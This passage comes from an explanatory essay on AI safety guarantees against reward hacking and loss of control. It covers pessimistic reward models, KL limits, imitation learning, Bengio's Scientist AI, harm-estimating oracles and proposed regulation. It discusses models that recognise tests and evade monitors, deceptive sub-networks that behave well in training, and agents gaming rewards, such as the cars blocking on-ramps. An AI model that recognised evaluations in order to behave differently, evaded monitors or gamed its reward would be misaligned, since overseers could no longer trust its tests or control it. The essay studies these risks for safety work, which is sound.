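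The theorem behind the method covers only policies that pick the best of several samples. Picking the best of 64 moves a policy at most 3.2 nats from the one that produced the samples, but the successful summariser ended up 114 nats from its starting point. The pessimism therefore extended much further than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown how far it can be trusted. A plan that the language model would produce only once in a trillion samples would almost certainly never come up in step 1, so its score would never be lowered directly.

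### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement to shrink the estimated value of an action:

score = value / (1 + λU)

Here U combines the disagreement among five value estimates with the disagreement among three simulated human annotators, and λ sets the strength of the discount. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that give a misleading reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6 percent, from 4,289.5 to 274. The agent's average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23, mostly because it stopped collecting the misleading reward. In another grid test, its true return was still negative, at −4.0, but better than an ordinary agent's −19.8.

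These numbers are weak evidence. The paper elsewhere gives different figures for the same size of grid, 10 visits against 141. More importantly, Singha programmed one of the annotators to give erratic rewards at the traps, so the disagreement marked the places to avoid. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, which is false for errors that every judge shares.

The formula also makes bad actions look better when the agent is uncertain about them. If 1 + λU is 4, a value of 8 shrinks to 2, but a value of −8 rises to −2. The paper's proofs about the score assume that values aren't negative. Golden Handcuffs treats the unknown as possibly terrible, whereas this formula moves uncertain values toward zero, and a large enough reward can still outweigh the discount.

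### Do networks resemble the ideal learner?

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that if deep networks work well because they approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, developers may be able to adapt existing methods to build Golden Handcuffs. Their evidence includes *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which studies networks that learn to give yes-or-no answers to strings of yes-or-no inputs. Complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones, but the networks' built-in bias toward simple rules is strong enough to cancel this out.

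This helps explain why a network usually learns a sensible rule. But the safety theorems depend on the learner still giving some weight to other rules. The ideal learner always assigns some probability to the possibility that a new event will lead to −L forever. A trained network computes a single function, and a preference for simplicity favors one that ignores this possibility, because that function is shorter to describe.

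Ordinary training does almost nothing to preserve such a suspicion. A network that gives a one-in-a-million probability to something that never happens scores only about 1.4 millionths of a bit worse per prediction than a network that gives it zero probability. The training data also contain no rewards of −L. Developers would have to add the suspicion some other way, perhaps with invented records in which new events lead to −L, and the protection would depend on which events they invented and how the network generalised from them.

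A rough resemblance to the ideal learner is more useful to an attacker than to a designer, because an agent can exploit an imitation of people by finding just one new situation in which the imitation allows simple behaviour that people would avoid. The Mixtral experiment found behaviour of this kind. The designer can give a guarantee only if the suspicion is strong enough for every simple event.

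### When the network pursues something else

Even a perfect approximation of pessimism would leave a second problem. Golden Handcuffs, for instance, deters only an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward. Training on a pessimistic reward has a similar weakness, because the trained network doesn't use the reward model to choose its actions and may have learned a different goal that happened to match the reward during training.

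Some guarantees don't depend on the goal the network has learned. Drawing 100 answers and returning one of them gives a 100-fold limit that holds however the scoring network ranks the answers. A handover rule that runs in separate software also holds regardless of the learned goal, as long as the agent can't influence it. But a proof that the agent has no incentive to tamper applies only if the agent acts on the incentives in the proof.

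Developers can therefore narrow the gap by moving the safety mechanism out of the trained network and into the program around it. For example, the program can use a pessimistic reward model to choose among answers while the system is in use. In the summary task, Xu and colleagues found that summaries chosen this way from 64 candidates won 39.2 percent of comparisons with human summaries, against 32.0 percent with the ordinary reward model. However, the trusted policy is usually a network too, and the program can't remove dangers that are already common in that policy's answers.

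### How to judge a claimed guarantee

1. Name the proposition. Find out which outcome it limits, over what period and with what probability.
2. Name the reference policy. It might be a group of people, recordings of them, or a network that imitates the recordings.
3. List the assumptions, and check whether they would still hold for an agent that was able to take over.
4. Find the approximation. Identify each part of the theorem that the developers replaced, and their evidence that the replacement does the same job.
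5. Test the agent in new situations, especially ones that are easy to describe and absent from its training.
6. Count the requests for help. Check when they happen, who answers them, and whether that person knows a safe action.

Suppose a company says its coding agent is safe because its KL divergence from the base model is 0.01 nats per token. That figure is an average per token, but a takeover would result from a whole session. Cohen and colleagues note that the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. For a session of 100,000 tokens, the total is 1,000 nats.

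A limit of 1,000 nats rules out almost nothing. The agent could make an outcome certain even if its probability under the base model were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. For example, it could copy the base model exactly for 99,000 tokens and then diverge from it by one nat on each of the last 1,000. This would let the agent write one particular script every time, if the base model gives each token of the script a probability of about 37 percent.

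Suppose the base model starts a takeover in one session out of a million, and the company wants to keep the agent's rate below one in a hundred. A KL limit guarantees this only if it is at most about 0.08 nats for the whole session, about 12,000 times tighter than the company's figure. Choosing the best of 100 complete sessions from the base model would give a stronger guarantee, even though its KL divergence from the base model can reach 3.6 nats. This method can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely, so the takeover rate would be at most one in 10,000.

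The reference policy is also a problem, because the base model imitates all sorts of code, including malware and careless scripts, not just the work of engineers the company trusts.

The company also assumes that its test sessions are representative. If the agent departs from the base model by 5,000 nats in one session out of 10,000, this raises the average by only half a nat per session. A test of 1,000 sessions would have a 90 percent chance of including no such session. The approximation is the strongest part of the claim, because a computer can calculate both networks' probabilities for every token the agent writes.

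An evaluator could test the agent in new situations by staging the first session in which the monitoring software is offline, or the first in which the agent finds an administrator's password. The evaluator should then measure the divergence on the tokens just after the event and ask trusted engineers what they would have done.

The company's claim doesn't mention requests for help. If the agent never asks, it has to guess whenever the base model's prediction of what a person would do is uncertain. If it makes 500 tool calls per session and asks about one percent of them, someone has to answer five questions each time. Those questions should cluster around new events. If they are spread evenly, the agent probably isn't detecting novelty.

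### Tests that the model recognises

If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in such situations is below 0.1 percent. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, only 300 tests are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to one percent. If it recognises every test, the evaluator can't use the results to set any upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

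When models recognise tests, their scores are also harder to compare. If a new model scores the same as its predecessor but recognises more of the tests, its score is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

Reading the model's written reasoning can help, since a model may write that it suspects a test. But this fails if the model can reason without writing it down or can control what its written reasoning shows. Evaluators can also test a monitor by telling a model to get past it. Because the model was following instructions, success would be evidence that it can evade the monitor, not that it would try to escape on its own. But a safety case that relies on the monitor to catch an escape holds only if the model lacks that ability.

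Evaluators also can't give a model a real chance to take over, so every test differs from the real situation in some way that a capable model might notice. If the model fails a test, that still shows it can do the harmful thing and sometimes does. Tests of the software around the model are more reliable than tests of its intentions. For example, developers can stage a new event and check that the handover rule calls a mentor, even if the model knows the event is staged. They must separately check that the model can't disguise a real event so that the rule misses it.

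## What safety costs, and the option of not training on rewards

A developer that could perfectly verify one of these designs might still not use it, because a competitor's unrestrained agent could be more useful. In *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of a March talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) lists pessimism, human imitation and myopia among the ways to stop an agent from seeking control of its reward. He adds that these methods "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability", and concludes that avoiding a race to the bottom will require international coordination.

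### What each restraint gives up

Part of this claim is true by definition. If two agents choose perfectly, the one that can pick any plan earns at least as much reward as one limited to a shorter list. The designs differ in which plans they exclude.

| Design | What it gives up | How it can still beat its human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic agents | Plans whose value becomes clear only later | By finding better steps among those an overseer would approve |
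| Agents close to a trusted policy | Results that people would almost never produce | By consistently doing what people do on their best days |
| Pessimistic agents and Golden Handcuffs | Being the first to do anything simple to describe | By combining familiar actions better, or choosing the good ones more often |
| Agents neutral about shutdown | Much of the extra value of long runs | By doing better within a run of any given length |
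| Pure imitators | Better decisions than people make | Only through speed, low cost and numbers |

The third column is consistent with Cohen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as every mentor almost all of the time. Commercially, though, it would compete with other companies' agents, and an unrestrained agent could outperform it even if it had surpassed all its mentors.

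However, earning more reward doesn't always make an agent more useful. The cars that blocked the on-ramps and the loan agent that hid nationality in its tone both earned more measured reward than their restrained versions but did a worse job. A developer would want the restraint in such cases anyway, as long as its customers could tell the difference. Restrained agents are hardest to sell when nobody can see that the reward is wrong. Restraint reduces an agent's usefulness most when the reward is accurate.

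It is harder to show that the loss is unavoidable, and there is no theorem that every safe agent must be less capable. But most of these designs lose capability for a similar reason. They can't distinguish a brilliant unfamiliar plan from a catastrophic one, so they give up both. A design that lost less capability would need more information about what people want, and these designs are attractive largely because they don't depend on that information.

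Whether developers race to remove safety restraints depends on how they weigh the danger. Suppose removing a restraint is worth 10 to a developer and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, which the developer counts as a loss of 600. The developer gains 10 and adds 6 to its expected loss, so it removes the restraint. If ten developers do this, their advantages over one another cancel out, and each faces an expected loss of about 57. They would all be better off agreeing to keep the restraint, though each would gain by breaking the agreement. If they counted the catastrophe as a loss of 1,500, they would all keep the restraint without an agreement.

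### Imitating people

Another option is to train without rewards. An imitation learner trains on records of what people did, then does what it predicts a person would do next. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), such a learner isn't generally meant to outperform the experts it copies.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An imitator that gained such control and accepted everyone's death would be imitating humans extremely badly, and its training pushes it to imitate them well. They also answer six arguments against this view, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking control of the rest.

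Two of these arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In 2008 he argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that the part of the system making them has accuracy as its goal and might seize control of the world to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is made. A model covering only that computation explains all of the part's experience, and is simpler than one that also covers its effects on the outside world. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person who plans requires the ability to plan, and that a good planner would see the use of taking control. The reply is that the imitator uses its planner to work out what a person would do. The planner may work out which emails would achieve some goal, but the argument doesn't show that the system would send them.

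Three more arguments are about an imitator that learns the wrong explanation of its data:

- David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to make sure of success, so the two ideas are easy to tell apart in the data.
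- In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe that it is the superintelligence in a story and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can write that a character takes over the world, but can't write a plan that would really work.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a stranger possibility in 2016. Some explanations of the data involve intelligent beings in another world who broadcast it, hoping that a predictor will trust them and later repeat a "mistake" that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to mimic from some range of worlds. A hypothesis that draws directly from that range explains the same data without the beings, so it is simpler.

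The sixth argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A part of the network with its own goal might imitate people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part need not believe that the world continues after the next training update. They also argue that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually replace the part that has its own goal. They are less confident about the second point because it depends on the network's architecture.

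The reply about beliefs also seems less secure for language models, because they learn from text that explains how developers train and release them. Some models already recognise some tests, but most of these have also been trained on rewards, so they are weak evidence about models trained only to imitate.

Cohen's earlier theorem is compatible with this optimism. It shows that an ideal imitator gives some probability to people maximising reward after a new event, but in the 60-bit example the guaranteed probability is only about one in 10¹⁸. An imitator that acts on its own predictions would hardly ever follow such an unlikely plan, unlike a reward maximiser held close to the imitator. The theorem sets only a minimum for this probability, so it doesn't prove that imitation is safe, but it does show why adding a reward can make a fairly safe imitator dangerous.

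The best reply to Cohen and Hutter may be in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. They point out that an AI with only human goals and ways of thinking could still become superhuman by communicating faster and running many copies. For example, 10,000 copies working at ten times human speed would do 100,000 years of work each year. Such an AI could be dangerous if it had ordinary human flaws or an ordinary instinct for self-preservation. The fact that no individual has taken over the world is weak evidence about a workforce like this. Cohen was more hopeful in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He said that imitators overseeing one another would be like an organisation of humans, but organisations of humans have seized whole countries.

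Careful behaviour may also be harder to copy than careless behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares learners that imitate a safe teacher with learners that imitate one who ignores safety. The tasks include flying a simulated quadcopter around risky areas and using customer-management software. Both groups did similarly well on the tasks they trained on, but the safe teacher's behaviour carried over considerably less well to new tasks.

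In the interview, Cohen called today's language models an "unholy hybrid" rather than pure imitators, because their strength came from imitating text but they also had some weak reinforcement learning on top. He agreed that predicting people might require more than human intelligence, which an imitator would waste on human-level actions. Retraining it towards a goal might let it use that intelligence fully. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to add rewards, even though the argument that imitators are safe assumes there are none.

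### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing an alternative at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. His "Scientist AI" would try to explain people's behaviour instead of copying it. In the 2025 proposal, a world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to help scientists, check the actions of other AI agents, and help build more advanced AI safely.

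*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed safety argument so far. Suppose the claim that a pill is harmless appears on a thousand web pages. An imitator learns that this is what people write about the pill. The Scientist AI's training data instead records that the claim appears on those pages, and the system has to estimate whether the pill is harmless as part of explaining why. The system likewise treats statements of people's goals as facts to explain, and doesn't adopt the goals.

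The training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after the system gives it. If a forecast of a bank failure comes true by causing a run on the bank, it earns no reward. The event can only enter the data for a later training run. Tasks that require action use separate code, which proposes actions and uses the predictor to estimate how likely they are to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, and recommends adding other, partly independent checks.

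The 2026 theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Dangerous here means that using the predictor, even with its harm check in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

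R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share.

They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

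The result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent, though, because a single misconception could cause all 10,000 at once. If one predictor in a million had such a misconception, R would be at least 10⁻⁶, and if training could multiply that share by 1,000, the bound would be no better than one in 1,000. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores, which could show that R is large but not that it is small.

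The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will add code that gives the predictor a goal. Such code would make the predictor part of an agent, and the predictor's owners might have the same competitive reasons as anyone else to build one.

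### Estimating the harm of an action

A safety check like this needs a trustworthy estimate of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe one by analogy with a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. If the committee always adopts the estimate of its most worried member, it will never underestimate the danger.

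Their oracle does this with theories in place of people. It keeps only the more plausible theories, using the same rule and constant α as the cautious imitator described earlier. The bound is that, with a probability the designer chooses, the true chance that an action causes harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories the oracle keeps.

Suppose the oracle keeps three theories, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which put an action's chance of causing harm at 0.1 percent, 0.2 percent and 20 percent, respectively. The weighted average is about 2 percent, so a check with a 5 percent limit would allow the action if it used the average. The oracle instead uses the 20 percent estimate and blocks the action.

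The weak point is that the bound applies only if the true theory is on the oracle's list. The online critique argues that checking whether the list contains an adequate model of the world is much the same problem the bound was meant to solve. That seems right for an agent that can do almost anything, but less so for a machine that can fail in only a few well-understood ways.

Even when the true theory is on the list, the guarantee can leave the agent with little reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the oracle on a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories of how the actions are rewarded. The game explodes if a single reward is too high, so the agent can't simply maximize reward. For the guarantee to hold with 95 percent confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the oracle blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α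 close to 1, it allowed nearly every action and usually underestimated the danger of those with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. At settings in between, it did roughly as well as a check based on the average.

The limit on harm also applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk of dying at each of the game's 25 steps has a 93 percent chance of dying during the game.

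The problem of the box and the camera also arises for the oracle. One theory may predict whether harm happens, and another whether someone records it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, and a small enough α probably keeps both on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the oracle can block the first attempt. But as with the pessimistic agent, a single accident could remove this protection.

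### Banning agents that nobody can test

If a safe design costs too much for companies to adopt by choice, governments could require restraint. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) presents a proposal about long-term planning agents. In the interview, Cohen and his host defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example.

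The main proposal is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report on their work. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful, and he wants the restrictions relaxed once researchers can identify those agents.

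The proposal relies on prevention because testing an agent would mean offering it either a real chance to escape, which is too dangerous, or a fake one, which a capable agent might recognise. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a method of fooling agents could work for years, with hundreds of papers supporting it, and then fail on the first agent that saw through it.

Regulators would still need to recognise a dangerous agent before anyone built it. Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, and estimating the computing power and kind of training that would produce them. Systems that only imitate humans would be exempt. He admitted that computing power is a crude measure and that the rules would also cover some safe systems. For agents developed abroad, he proposed treaties with verification, or limits on other countries' access to the necessary resources.

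Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate instead of by the scale of computing, which existing regulations often use. An agent may get much of its ability from the computing it does while running, so a limit on training could miss it. Autonomy is easier to observe than motive, but regulating by autonomy would treat an imitator and a reward maximiser alike if they worked with equal independence.

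California's SB 1047, the best-known American AI safety bill of 2024, instead focused on severe harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen supported it but said it wasn't really about loss of control. The governor vetoed it that September. In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter again urged regulators to treat imitators separately, so that disputes over safer systems wouldn't delay limits on long-term planners.

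A law based on training method would have to deal with hybrids, such as a model that learns from human text for most of its training and from rewards for the rest. Regulators could ask for the length of the training episodes and the discount factor, which developers set themselves and can easily report. These settings show how far ahead the training counted rewards but, as with MONA, not how far ahead the finished network plans.
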